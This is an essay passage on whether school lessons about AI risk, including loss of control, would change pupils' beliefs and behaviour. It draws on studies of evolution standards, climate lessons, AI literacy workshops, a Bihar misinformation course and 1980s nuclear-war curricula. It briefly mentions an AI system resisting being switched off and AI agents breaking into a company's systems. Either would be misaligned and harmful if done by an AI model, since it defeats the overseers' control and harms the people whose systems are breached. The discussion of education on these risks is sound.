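Critics on the other side think that even a balanced lesson favours people who worry about human extinction, because teaching the topic implies that it deserves class time. Dietterich made a similar complaint about the survey, whose questions he thought promoted the idea of an existential threat. A lesson on extinction also takes time from teaching about bias, fraud and other harms that people already face.

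This is partly right, since choosing a topic does signal that it matters. But leaving it out also sends a signal, which would be an odd one in 2026, when company employees, cabinet members and newspapers are arguing about loss of control in public. Pupils will hear about it whether or not a teacher helps them think about it. AI Impacts defends its survey in a similar way. People used to assume that nobody who worked in AI feared extinction, and the answers showed otherwise, even if the numbers are poor forecasts.

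A teacher can also discuss a danger without endorsing a remedy. The judge in Dimmock's case ruled that English schools may show a one-sided film if they don't promote its politics. Likewise, a teacher can explain the case for slowing AI development without asking anyone to support it.

The complaint about time is harder to dismiss. If the UCL survey is right, most AI researchers worry more about something other than extinction, so a course that spent half its hours on extinction would misrepresent their views even if every hour were balanced. One or two lessons in a longer unit on AI seems about right. The teacher could begin by asking the class the survey's question, before anyone mentions extinction, and then compare the pupils' answers with the researchers'.

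## Whether evolution standards changed adult beliefs

In a study published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2024, Arold found that standards on evolution changed what pupils believed as adults. Americans who entered high school under fuller standards knew more about evolution by the end of school. As adults, they were more likely to accept it and slightly more likely to work in the life sciences. The fights over standards would matter much less if pupils grew up to believe the same things whichever side won. That seemed quite possible, since teachers can ignore standards, parents and churches have years to make their own case, and most adults have forgotten most of their high school biology.

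The result on acceptance is the surprising one, because national opinion on human origins had barely moved between 1982 and 2007.

### A score for each state's standards

Comparing adults from different states can't show the effect of evolution standards. Someone educated in Massachusetts would probably be more likely to accept evolution than someone educated in Mississippi even if the two states had identical standards. Arold therefore needed to measure how each state's standards changed over time.

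He used a score from 0 to 1, based on grades that Lawrence Lerner gave the standards in 2000 and Louise Mead and Anton Mates gave them in 2009. A state earned credit for using the word "evolution", covering biological, human, geological and cosmological evolution, and connecting them. It lost credit for creationist jargon and textbook disclaimers. A score of 0 means the standards left evolution out or gave a creationist version of it, and 1 means they covered it comprehensively. Lerner considered 0.60 to 0.79 satisfactory.

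| State | Score in 2000 | Score in 2009 | Year of last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2007 |
| Florida | 0.16 | 0.91 | 2008 |
| Wyoming | 0.36 | 0.61 | 2003 |
| Connecticut | 1.00 | 0.59 | 2004 |
| Texas | 0.64 | 0.46 | 2009 |
| Oregon | 0.82 | 0.82 | No change |

(Lerner actually gave Kansas −0.18, because he thought its standards were uniquely extreme. Arold rounded this up to 0.)

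The 22 increases averaged 0.36, while the 15 cuts averaged 0.13. Eight of the cuts were 0.07 or smaller. Different people did the grading in 2000 and 2009, so some of these small cuts may just reflect a stricter grader.

### Comparing pupils a few years apart

Suppose a state raises the score of its evolution standards from 0.4 to 0.7. Of the people who started high school just before the change, 50 percent accept evolution as adults, compared with 62 percent of those who started just after it. In a state that did not change its standards, acceptance rises from 55 to 57 percent over the same years. Two of the 12 points would probably have happened anyway, so the other 10 are attributed to the new standards. Dividing 10 by 0.3, the increase in the score, gives an effect of about 33 points for a full move from 0 to 1.

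Arold made this kind of comparison across all the states at once with the following equation, slightly simplified here:

Y = β × Score + γ × X + δ (state) + λ (entry year) + θ (survey year) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a person accepts evolution. Score is the state's score when that person entered high school, because pupils usually take biology in their first year. The key number is β, the change in the outcome when the score goes from 0 to 1.

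The other terms control for rival explanations. X stands for personal characteristics such as sex, race, parents' education and childhood religion, and γ for how much each of them matters. The state term δ controls for lasting differences between states such as Massachusetts and Mississippi. The entry-year term λ controls for changes that affected a whole generation of pupils nationwide, and the survey-year term θ for anything peculiar to the year of the survey. The error term ε is whatever remains.

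This method fails if something else changed in a state at the same time as its standards and affected only the younger pupils. A church scandal that put people of all ages off religion wouldn't matter much, because it would affect pupils who were taught under the old standards as well as those taught under the new ones. Arold also argues that the exact year of a change is close to random, since it depends on election dates and on when board members' terms end.

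### What the fuller standards changed

The September 2022 working paper gives these estimates for a full move from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution questions answered correctly in 12th grade | 32% | +5.8 points | 15,520 |
| Adults who accept human evolution | 58% | +33.3 points | 1,801 |
| Adults who work in life sciences | 0.15% | +0.035 points | 6,460,650 |

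The knowledge results come from a national science test. In his account for general readers, Arold reported gains of 10.1 points for girls, 1.0 for boys, and 12.7 for pupils without a computer at home. Pupils with few other ways to learn science may depend more on school, although the gaps between richer and poorer pupils were small enough to be due to chance.

He measured acceptance of evolution with the General Social Survey, which asks adults whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. About a tenth of respondents answered a question about elephants instead, and excluding them made little difference to his results.

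Hardly any state's score moves from 0 to 1. If the effect is linear, a more ordinary reform that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 would increase acceptance by about 10 points. Florida's much larger change would increase it by about 25 points, and the cut in Texas would reduce it by about 6.

Acceptance may not rise steadily as standards improve, however. When Arold divided standards into those above and below a cut-off, the difference was largest at a cut-off of 0.4, with standards above it raising acceptance by 24.5 points. At a cut-off of 0.9, the difference was 11.7 points and could easily have been due to chance. Covering evolution reasonably well in the standards may therefore matter more than perfecting the text.

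The increase in life-science jobs was about 3.5 more people in every 10,000 (0.04 percentage points, rounded). That is small, but it is 23 percent of the average because so few people do this work. Most of the increase was in biology, which fits the explanation that lessons on evolution caused it. But jobs in the physical sciences rose by a similar amount, which fits less well. The jobs result is also the weakest statistically, just missing the usual threshold for significance under the strictest correction for testing several occupations at once.

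### How persuasive the lessons were

A persuasion rate is the share of people not already convinced who change their view because they received a message. It can be used to compare messages whose audiences started with different opinions. If 90 percent of an audience already agrees, a campaign can raise agreement by at most 10 percentage points.

Arold calculated a persuasion rate of 79 percent for the evolution standards by dividing the 33.3-point effect by the 42 percent of the sample who didn't accept evolution. For comparison, he cited rates of 3 to 8 percent from a study of Fox News and voting, and a high of 65 percent among studies of the media.

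The 79 percent persuasion rate is probably too high even if the 33 points are correct. Most people in the sample had gone to school under standards that covered some evolution, so many had already received part of the message. The average score was 0.63. If acceptance rises linearly with the score, it would be about 37 percent at a score of 0, leaving 63 percent of people to persuade. Dividing 33.3 by 63 gives a persuasion rate of about 53 percent, which is still very high for a few weeks of biology.

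The effect varied with religious upbringing. Moving from 0 to 1 increased acceptance by 44.6 points among people raised as mainline Protestants, but by 17.6 points among those raised as evangelicals. Mainline Protestants tend to hold moderate views on evolution, so more of them may have been open to persuasion. The estimate for Black adults was 70.6 points, which is hard to believe and probably reflects the small sample of 330.

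### Religion and politics

Arold found no significant effect of evolution standards on any of 13 measures of religious belief and practice, including belief in God, prayer and churchgoing, although some parents fear that lessons on evolution will make their children lose their faith. He also found no significant effect on 17 political measures, including party loyalty and views on abortion and gun control.

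These results should reassure parents somewhat, but they are imprecise. The average effect on the religious measures was a fall of 2.9 points, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 10, so a modest loss of faith could have gone undetected. Acceptance of evolution rose far more than religiosity could plausibly have fallen, which suggests that people can come to accept evolution without giving up their religion.

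### How far to trust the 33 points

The estimate for acceptance is based on 1,801 people across about 50 states and 19 entry years, which is fewer than two people on average for each combination of state and year. The 95 percent range is therefore wide, from about 12 to 54 points. For the ordinary reform from 0.4 to 0.7, this means an increase of between about 4 and 16 points.

The estimate also depends on the method. Without controlling for personal characteristics, it was 20.5 points and not statistically significant. If the timing of reforms were close to random, adding those controls should have made the estimate more precise without changing it much, but it rose by more than half. In other checks it ranged from 26 to 63 points. The estimate was always positive, but because it can double under a reasonable alternative method, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its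 size.

Arold ran several placebo tests, which look for effects where there shouldn't be any. Fuller evolution standards didn't improve pupils' answers on nine other science topics, such as climate and energy. They also didn't improve adults' answers to other science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. If a general rise in enthusiasm for science had caused the evolution results, it should have improved these answers too.

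Private schools provide another test because state standards don't bind them. The estimated effect on their pupils' knowledge of evolution was close to zero, as expected. But with only 3,160 private-school pupils, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in public schools.

In a harsher test, he shuffled the reform years among the states that had changed their standards and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. One shuffle in 20 produced an effect on acceptance of at least 30.5 points, not far below the actual estimate of 33.3. A shuffled date is often only a few years from the true one, so some shuffles should show an effect too. Even so, this is much weaker evidence than the main analysis, in which chance alone would produce so large an effect about three times in a thousand.

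The dates are also a problem. Sixteen of the 37 reforming states changed their standards more than once between 2000 and 2009, and the study counts only the last change in each. Kansas is the worst case, because its board changed course three times in those years. In the data, every pupil who entered high school there before 2007 has a score of 0, including those who entered when the standards covered evolution well.

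Texas has the opposite problem, because the sample ends with pupils who entered high school in 2009. Only one Texas year group therefore counts as having the weaker standards, and those pupils would usually have taken biology before the textbooks changed in 2011.

Arold expects errors from earlier reforms to make the effect look smaller than it was, as random errors usually do. When he included only people from states with a single reform, the estimate rose to 39 points, though that sample had only 709 people.

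The estimated effect of cuts is harder to explain. In a separate analysis of states that reduced their coverage, acceptance fell by 27 points, which Arold regards as close to his main result. But the method he used there normally estimates the effect of the changes states actually made, and those averaged only 0.13. If a full move changes acceptance by 33 points, a cut of that size should lower it by about 4. Deleting a few phrases seems unlikely to do six or seven times as much. For states that expanded coverage, the estimated rise was 20 points, which is more in proportion to the changes but not statistically significant.

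Nobody seems to have replicated the study yet. *Advice for weighting the results of conjoint analyses/experiments*, a page on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes three papers that found large, robust effects of a Norwegian reform that had never happened. At least two of the papers convinced referees at top economics journals. The evolution reforms did happen, but the Norwegian case shows that passing many robustness checks is weaker evidence than it sounds, which is a reason to want a replication.

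Fuller standards probably did increase acceptance of evolution, but by less than 33 points for a move from 0 to 1, because small studies that find a clear effect tend to exaggerate it, and this one is small where it matters most. The study also can't show much about beliefs later in life, since nearly everyone who had started high school under revised standards was still under 30 at the last survey, in 2016.

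### Knowing the theory and accepting it

Oddly, the standards raised test scores by about 6 points but acceptance of evolution by 33. If pupils accept evolution because they understand it better, we might expect test scores to have risen more.

But people can understand a theory without accepting it. In a survey discussed in *Do people who deny evolution know less about it than others?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014), 81 percent of Americans knew what the theory of evolution maintains, but only 55 percent agreed with it, so at least 26 percent understood it without accepting it. Knowledge still seems to matter somewhat. *No Missing Link* challenges earlier research that gave it a negligible role, and concludes that people who know more about evolution are more likely to accept it. This is only a correlation, however, and people who already accept evolution may be more inclined to read about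 it.

Pupils may also keep accepting evolution after they have forgotten how natural selection works, because their school treated it as ordinary science. Data on how teachers spent their time provide a little evidence for this. Using a 2007 survey, Arold compared similar teachers in the same region. Those in states with a score of 1 were 33 percentage points more likely to spend at least five class hours on evolution than those in states with a score of 0, but they were not significantly more likely to emphasise the scientific consensus. The standards may therefore have worked mainly by giving evolution more time, although a comparison of different states in a single year can't establish this.

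### Other reforms that tried to change beliefs

The best-known study of a political curriculum comes from China, where provinces introduced new politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones. Students who had used the new books thought better of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed.

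Arold reports that the highest persuasion rates in that study were 50 percent for not investing in a bond and 47 percent for trusting the local government. Chinese pupils had to study the textbooks for exams and could hear relatively little public criticism of them, whereas American pupils could hear the case against evolution at home, in church and sometimes from their biology teacher. American standards therefore seem unlikely to have been much more persuasive, which is another reason to prefer a figure closer to 53 percent than to 79.

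Schools can also affect religious belief when they teach religion. In *Do School Curricula Matter to Students in the Long Run?*, Arold (2023) cites research on German states that stopped making religious education compulsory and let pupils choose ethics instead. Pupils affected by that change were less religious as adults. Arold detected no such effect from American lessons on evolution, so a curriculum may change what pupils believe about the subject taught but leave most of their other beliefs intact.

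In the 1970s, Indonesia's government built about 61,000 public elementary schools, partly to strengthen national identity and limit the influence of religion. Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx found that Islamic schools responded by opening secondary schools for the growing number of children who wanted to continue their education, and by putting more religion in the curriculum. Religious education and religiosity increased overall, the opposite of what the government wanted.

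American opponents of a curriculum have similar options, including private schools, home schooling and free materials for teachers. The results for evolution already reflect some of this opposition, since the General Social Survey includes adults who went to private schools or learned at home. But they don't account for a campaign on the scale of the Indonesian one.

### What this means for lessons on AI

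A persuasion rate is useful only when people ought to believe the claim being taught. This is true of evolution and of some claims about AI. For example, chatbots do invent sources, so a state could reasonably count its lessons a success if more adults knew this ten years later.

Arold suggests that standards might have even larger effects on topics less controversial than evolution. This is plausible, but there are often fewer people left to convince of uncontroversial facts. If 90 percent of pupils already knew that chatbots invent sources, a persuasion rate of 79 percent would raise that share by only about 8 percentage points.

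Loss of control is different because experts disagree widely about how likely it is. If new standards led to a 33-point rise in the share of adults who believed that AI will escape human control, or in the share who were certain that it won't, the lessons would have been indoctrination. The evolution results are a reason for care because they suggest that whoever writes the standards can influence people's beliefs for years.

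A better measure of success would be whether former pupils know that researchers' estimates of AI risk range from almost nothing to very high, and whether they can give a good argument for each side. Lessons could improve both without changing the average pupil's own estimate, so a survey that asked only "Are you worried about AI?" would not detect the improvement.

Lessons on everyday AI harms, such as deepfakes, probably won't also teach pupils about loss of control. Evolution standards had no detectable effect on knowledge of other science topics, even related ones such as reproduction. A state that wants pupils to understand why an AI system might resist being switched off will have to include that topic in its standards.

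Lasting effects are also less clearly desirable for lessons about AI, because they go out of date quickly. Someone who learned in 2023 what chatbots couldn't do may have been wrong by 2025, and a persuasive lesson would have made the mistake harder to correct.

Researchers could test AI standards the way Arold tested evolution standards, but only if somebody prepares for it. He could do his study because Lerner had graded nearly every state's standards in 2000, before most of the changes, and because a national survey was already asking adults about evolution. Maryland has to add AI literacy to its standards by June 2027, and other states may follow in different years. Somebody would need to grade the states' standards on AI risk before then and add a few questions about it to a large survey, preferably one that interviews far more than two people per state each year.

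## What climate and AI lessons change in the short run

Maryland's pupils won't be adults for years, so the current evidence on the effects of AI lessons comes from experiments on single lessons and short courses. These experiments can show cause and effect more convincingly than a study of state standards, because the researcher decides who gets the lesson. But most of them end within days, and any change in pupils' views may fade within months.

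### One lesson on why the planet is warming

For *Complex influences of mechanistic knowledge, worldview, and quantitative reasoning on climate change*, Zummo, Donovan and Busch (2021) ran a randomised trial with 357 American pupils in grades 9 to 11. All the pupils analysed temperature and rainfall data in a lesson, and about half also learned how burning fossil fuels strengthens the greenhouse effect. The pupils then wrote a reply to someone who doubted climate change because "it's natural for weather to change."

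Pupils who had learned how climate change works were more likely to say they accepted it. In NC State's *Lessons for Educators on Teaching Climate Change*, Busch says this knowledge accounted for 2 percent of the variation between pupils, while other factors, including worldview, accounted for 25 percent.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because the lesson lasted 45 minutes and the pupils had been absorbing their worldviews for about fifteen years. In an experiment with two equal groups, 2 percent of the variation corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and few 45-minute lessons on any subject do much better. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would move an average pupil ahead of about 62 percent of the comparison group.

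The lesson's effect didn't seem to depend on pupils' politics, so it moved both sides without closing the gap between them. Zummo and colleagues found that the gap was wider among pupils who reasoned well with numbers. Liberals with this skill were more likely than other liberals to accept human-caused warming, while conservatives with it were less likely than other conservatives to do so. The skilled conservatives often acknowledged the temperature data but attributed the warming to natural causes that the lesson hadn't covered. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or using one's intelligence to defend what one's side already believes. Teaching more statistics may therefore not settle the argument.

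Ranney and Clark are more optimistic. Their first experiments showed that almost no Americans could explain the basic mechanism of global warming. Between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction improved people's understanding lastingly and increased acceptance of climate change among both liberals and conservatives. Seven well-chosen statistics also increased acceptance. But in their last experiment, misleading statistics reduced acceptance and made people far less confident in what they knew. Groups that supply free lessons to teachers can therefore mislead students as quickly as they can inform them.

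Understanding and acceptance don't always change together, as the evolution results also suggested. In *Supporting Climate Change Understanding with Novel Data Estimation Instruction, and Epistemic Prompts*, undergraduates who worked with climate data held fewer misconceptions afterwards than those who read an explanatory text, but the two groups found climate change about equally plausible.

### Whether pupils copy their teachers

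Teachers' politics affect how they teach climate change, but pupils don't necessarily pick up their teachers' doubts. Stevenson, Peterson and Bradshaw (2016), in *How Climate Change Beliefs among U.S. Teachers Do and Do Not Translate*, surveyed 24 middle school science teachers and 369 of their pupils in coastal North Carolina. Pupils were more likely to believe that warming was happening if their teacher believed it, but a teacher's view of the cause had no detectable relationship with pupils' views. Thirty percent of pupils thought humans caused most of the warming, although only 12 percent had a teacher who thought so.

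Stevenson and colleagues conclude that pupils can work out for themselves that humans are causing climate change if given the facts. The evidence for this encouraging conclusion is thin. If 12 percent of pupils had a teacher who blamed mainly humans, the study probably included only about three such teachers. Pupils who scored higher on the climate knowledge test were more likely to blame humans, but the test included a question on whether human activities cause most of the increase in greenhouse gases. The survey also didn't record what teachers said in class, and a teacher with private doubts may still teach what is in the textbook.

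### Lessons that reach parents

Lawson et al. (2019) tested whether children could change their parents' minds. They randomly assigned middle school science teachers, also in coastal North Carolina, to teach a climate course or continue their usual teaching. The course had four activities on weather, climate and local wildlife, followed by a field project. Pupils also interviewed their parents about changes in the weather. The researchers surveyed 238 families near the beginning and end of the school year.

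On a scale of concern from −8 to +8, children who took the course gained 2.05 points more than other children. Their parents gained 4.29 points more than other parents, although the course didn't teach adults. Conservative parents and fathers, who started out the least concerned, gained the most. Daughters raised their parents' concern more than sons did.

Parents' views apparently changed twice as much as those of the children persuading them, which is a reason for caution. Lawson et al. attribute the parents' change entirely to the children's, but in their statistical model the course still has a clear effect on parents after accounting for the children's concern. The interview may have prompted parents to think about the subject directly. The sample was also small and probably unusual. The researchers invited 100 teachers, of whom 26 committed and 15 stayed for both years. All 15 taught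 the course in the second year, so that year's families had no control group of their own.

An interview with parents would be easy to add to an AI unit, and it would tell them about the lessons before they heard from an angry neighbour. But this study recommends children as "a communication pathway that is resilient to longstanding socio-ideological barriers", and a parent who suspects schools of recruiting children could read that aloud at a board meeting as support for that suspicion.

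### What AI literacy courses change

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), the best recent classroom experiment on AI, measured how pupils used a chatbot. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school took a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work, why they make mistakes and how to check their answers. Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out important information.

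Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the bad prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the comparison group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, while the comparison group did so 28 percent of the time. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better final scores.

These are useful gains for two hours' work, though the pupils still accepted half of the bad prompts. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop taught pupils to use a chatbot better, but the study didn't test whether they could decide when not to use one, which many educators consider part of AI literacy.

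Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru got a more discouraging result in a 2025 experiment with high school pupils. They randomly chose some pupils to read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Pupils followed the wrong suggestions about half the time, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions. The French pupils had practised checking answers, while these pupils had only read about the problem, which may explain the difference. A lesson that only tells teenagers to be careful may make them more distrustful without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

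Surveys that ask pupils how much they have learned are a poor substitute for such tests. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits didn't reliably predict how they behaved. This weakens studies such as *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), which relied on pupils' reports of their own knowledge and confidence. It surveyed 205 pupils before one-off workshops and 163 afterwards.

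Trust is hard to interpret too, because the right amount depends on the task. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who role-played a language model in training scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on AI literacy than 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because both had learned about AI's limitations, so the role-play may not have caused the drop. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study of medical AI in which general digital literacy was associated with more trust, while AI literacy was associated with less. It argues that good teaching helps people judge when to rely on AI, rather than simply making them trust it more. It also warns that very experienced users may rely on AI too much.

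Nobody appears to have followed pupils who learned about AI risk into adulthood. There has hardly been time, since a fifteen-year-old who had a lesson on ChatGPT in early 2023 is about nineteen now. Even a follow-up after a few months would be an improvement. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a randomised trial that compares AI lessons with no lessons and later checks what people do with AI. It cites evidence that people's resistance to misinformation starts to weaken about 13 days after a lesson unless they get a reminder, so a test after two days would miss the decline.

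### Why people who know less about AI want it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, the opposite of what most people assume. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how far they would use it for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it at all to submitting its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers would correspond to a rating about half a point lower.

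Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that writes a love poem inspires more awe in someone who assumes it must have feelings than in someone who knows it has learned patterns from a great many poems. The explanation fits their finding that the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more were keener on AI.

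The people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it but also more afraid of its effect on humanity. If lessons have the effect this correlation suggests, an ordinary AI literacy course could make pupils less enthusiastic about chatbots and less worried about catastrophe. Teachers therefore may not be able to rely on knowledge of AI to make pupils concerned about losing control of it.

But these studies measured what people already knew, without teaching them anything. People who dislike AI may read more about it, or a third factor may explain both the knowledge and the dislike. To find out what lessons do, researchers would have to give them to some people and not others, then ask both groups separately about their use of AI and their fear of it.

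### What arguments about catastrophe do

Some critics of teaching about catastrophe think it will distract pupils from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim with 10,800 American and British adults. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

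The items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present-day harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried people more throughout. In the second of the three experiments, people who read about catastrophe seemed to rate the impact of present-day harms slightly lower, but the third experiment didn't replicate this.

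So people seem able to worry about two things at once. But lessons on catastrophe still take class time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiment leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects institutions' agendas and funding.

A longer and livelier presentation can have a larger effect. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An interviewer then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after, grouped by how much they had already heard about the subject:

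| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before.)

People new to the subject changed their views the most, and nearly every pupil would be new to it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This is a bad sign for schools, because an hour's introduction to a question that divides experts should leave most people less sure of their first answer.

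The study had no control group, and Soares was one of its two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, and some may have raised their estimates out of politeness. A sceptic who spoke as well as Soares might have lowered the newcomers' estimates just as much. That would be worth testing before schools invite outside speakers from either side.

Campaigners have tested messages for a different purpose, to mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the ones about jobs and children had the most potential. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

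This is useful advice for a campaign, which needs people to act, but a poor guide to a curriculum. The test also predates 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company's systems, so loss of control may now seem less abstract.

### Six hours of lessons in Bihar

The strongest evidence that a school course can change how teenagers judge information comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In about half the villages, chosen at random, pupils took a course on health misinformation. The other pupils took basic conversational English, so that both groups had equally regular classes.

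The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Pupils learned how false claims spread, how their own biases work and how to check a source. In the last session they acted out a family dinner at which a child has to deal with a parent who believes something false. This is hard in a place where children aren't supposed to contradict their elders.

In the weeks after the course, these pupils were 0.32 standard deviations better than the English group at telling true health claims from false ones. Belief that cow urine cures COVID-19 fell especially sharply. The pupils were also less inclined to share false stories or rely on traditional remedies for serious illness. About four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 randomly chosen pupils and still found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. The pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better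 at judging political news, which the course had not covered. Their parents had improved too.

Amar and colleagues also checked whether the course had made pupils doubt everything. The pupils trusted true statements slightly less at first, but this effect had disappeared four months later. The pupils in Puppart and Aru's experiment, who had only read a text, learned to ignore good advice along with bad. Repeated practice may explain the difference.

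The course had less effect on what pupils were willing to do. The researchers offered them a chance to win a subscription to either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited them to volunteer against misinformation in their communities. The course did not change these choices overall, although boys became more willing. The misinformation and English courses had different teachers, recruited by different organisations, so some of the effect may be due to better teaching.

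An American district would find it hard to copy the Bihar course exactly. The organisers hired teachers for it, promised pupils a government certificate and sent monitors to check that classes took place. Only about one pupil in nine owned a phone, so American teenagers would see far more competing information after class. Schoenberger also reports a concern that governments may not want such a course if their own politicians benefit from misinformation. The researchers plan a follow-on study in Brazilian public schools to find out which teaching method works best.

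The Bihar course took six hours. New York City's two 45-minute modules a year will also add up to six hours if a pupil gets them in all four years of high school, so the amount of time is realistic. But Bihar's pupils had a session every few weeks, while New York's may wait months between modules and forget the first before the second.

Bihar is a good model for lessons on deepfakes and chatbot errors, where pupils can practise finding the right answer. It is a weaker guide for lessons on loss of control of AI, because there is no agreement on how likely that is.

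### Whether lessons frighten children

None of these AI studies followed up with participants to find out whether the material had upset them. This is a serious gap, because parents who object to lessons on human extinction will probably start by saying the lessons scare children.

Many young people are already frightened about the climate. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show that schools caused this, since young people also watch the news and live through floods and heatwaves. Most teenagers still don't want adults to avoid the subject. *Teens Know Climate Change Is Real* (Will and Prothero, 2022) reported that 65 percent of 1,055 American teenagers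 surveyed wanted to learn more about how climate change will affect the future, and only 10 percent wanted to learn nothing more about it.

The evidence is mixed on the usual advice, which is to teach pupils what they can do. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed about 290 twelve-year-olds and found that those who coped with climate change by concentrating on what they could do themselves were more engaged, but also tended to feel worse in general. This may be because personal responsibility for the climate is a lot for a twelve-year-old to take on. Children who found reasons for hope, such as trust in scientists and others working on the problem, tended to be happier.

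Acting with other people may help more. In a study published in 2022, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Students with more climate anxiety had more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. It was no weaker among those who took individual action, such as saving energy. Neither survey can establish cause and effect, because people who are already coping well may find it easier to feel hopeful or join a campaign.

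Ann Reid, then director of the National Center for Science Education, gave Will and Prothero similar advice. She called it "kind of a terrible thing" to have pupils calculate their own carbon footprints and stop there, because this suggests that individuals can solve the problem. She also didn't want teachers to leave pupils feeling powerless. Climate teachers mostly do what she warned against, since far more of them discuss turning off lights than government policy.

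This creates an awkward choice for AI lessons, because pupils can do little about loss of control themselves. Telling them about campaigns and laws might make them feel less helpless, but it is also the part of the lesson most likely to bring complaints about politics.

American schools faced much the same problem with nuclear war in the 1980s. In 1983 the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, published a junior high school unit called *Choices*. It covered the effects of nuclear weapons, the arms race and ways of resolving conflict. President Reagan accused its makers of trying to frighten and brainwash children. The Washington Post called it political indoctrination, and the rival American Federation of Teachers also criticised it. In their 1985 article *Terrorizing Children*,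 Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn argued that adults were using children's supposed fears to promote their own politics.

Supporters replied that children were already afraid and that silence made their fear worse. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack had surveyed more than a thousand pupils and reported that many were deeply troubled by the nuclear threat. Critics pointed out that the pupils weren't a random sample and that the questions encouraged gloomy answers. Better evidence came from a national survey of high school seniors. The share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7 percent in 1975 to about 31 percent in 1982.

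Most of that rise came before *Choices* existed, so the unit can't have caused it. But this doesn't show that the lessons calmed anyone. Researchers measured children's fears far more often than they measured the lessons' effect on them, and neither side's main claim got a proper test. Schools could avoid repeating this mistake by giving an AI unit to half their classes in the autumn and the rest in the spring, then asking all the pupils about worry and sleep a month after the first group finishes.

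Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear warnings affected people because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. There are no equivalent pictures for AI, so a lesson on losing control of it may frighten pupils less than the nuclear lessons did. It could also frighten some pupils more, because they can imagine any outcome.

Ojala's results suggest that a teacher might comfort pupils by telling them about the experts working on the problem. This is harder with AI than with climate change because some of the people building AI are alarmed, so the teacher shouldn't claim that the experts have everything under control. But she can truthfully tell her class that many researchers think the worst outcome is unlikely, that others are working to prevent it, and that nobody expects a fifteen-year-old to solve the problem.

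## Whether warnings change behaviour: sex education

People judge sex education mainly by what teenagers do, whereas they judge lessons on evolution by what pupils understand and believe. If a school teaches contraception and pregnancies among its pupils don't fall, few parents will care that the class did well on the test. Lessons on AI scams or companion chatbots should also be judged by what pupils do, since a pupil who can define a scam but still falls for one has gained very little.

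Sex education has had many more trials than AI lessons. Pupils usually learn something from it, but they often behave much as they would have without it.

### How federal money shaped abstinence lessons

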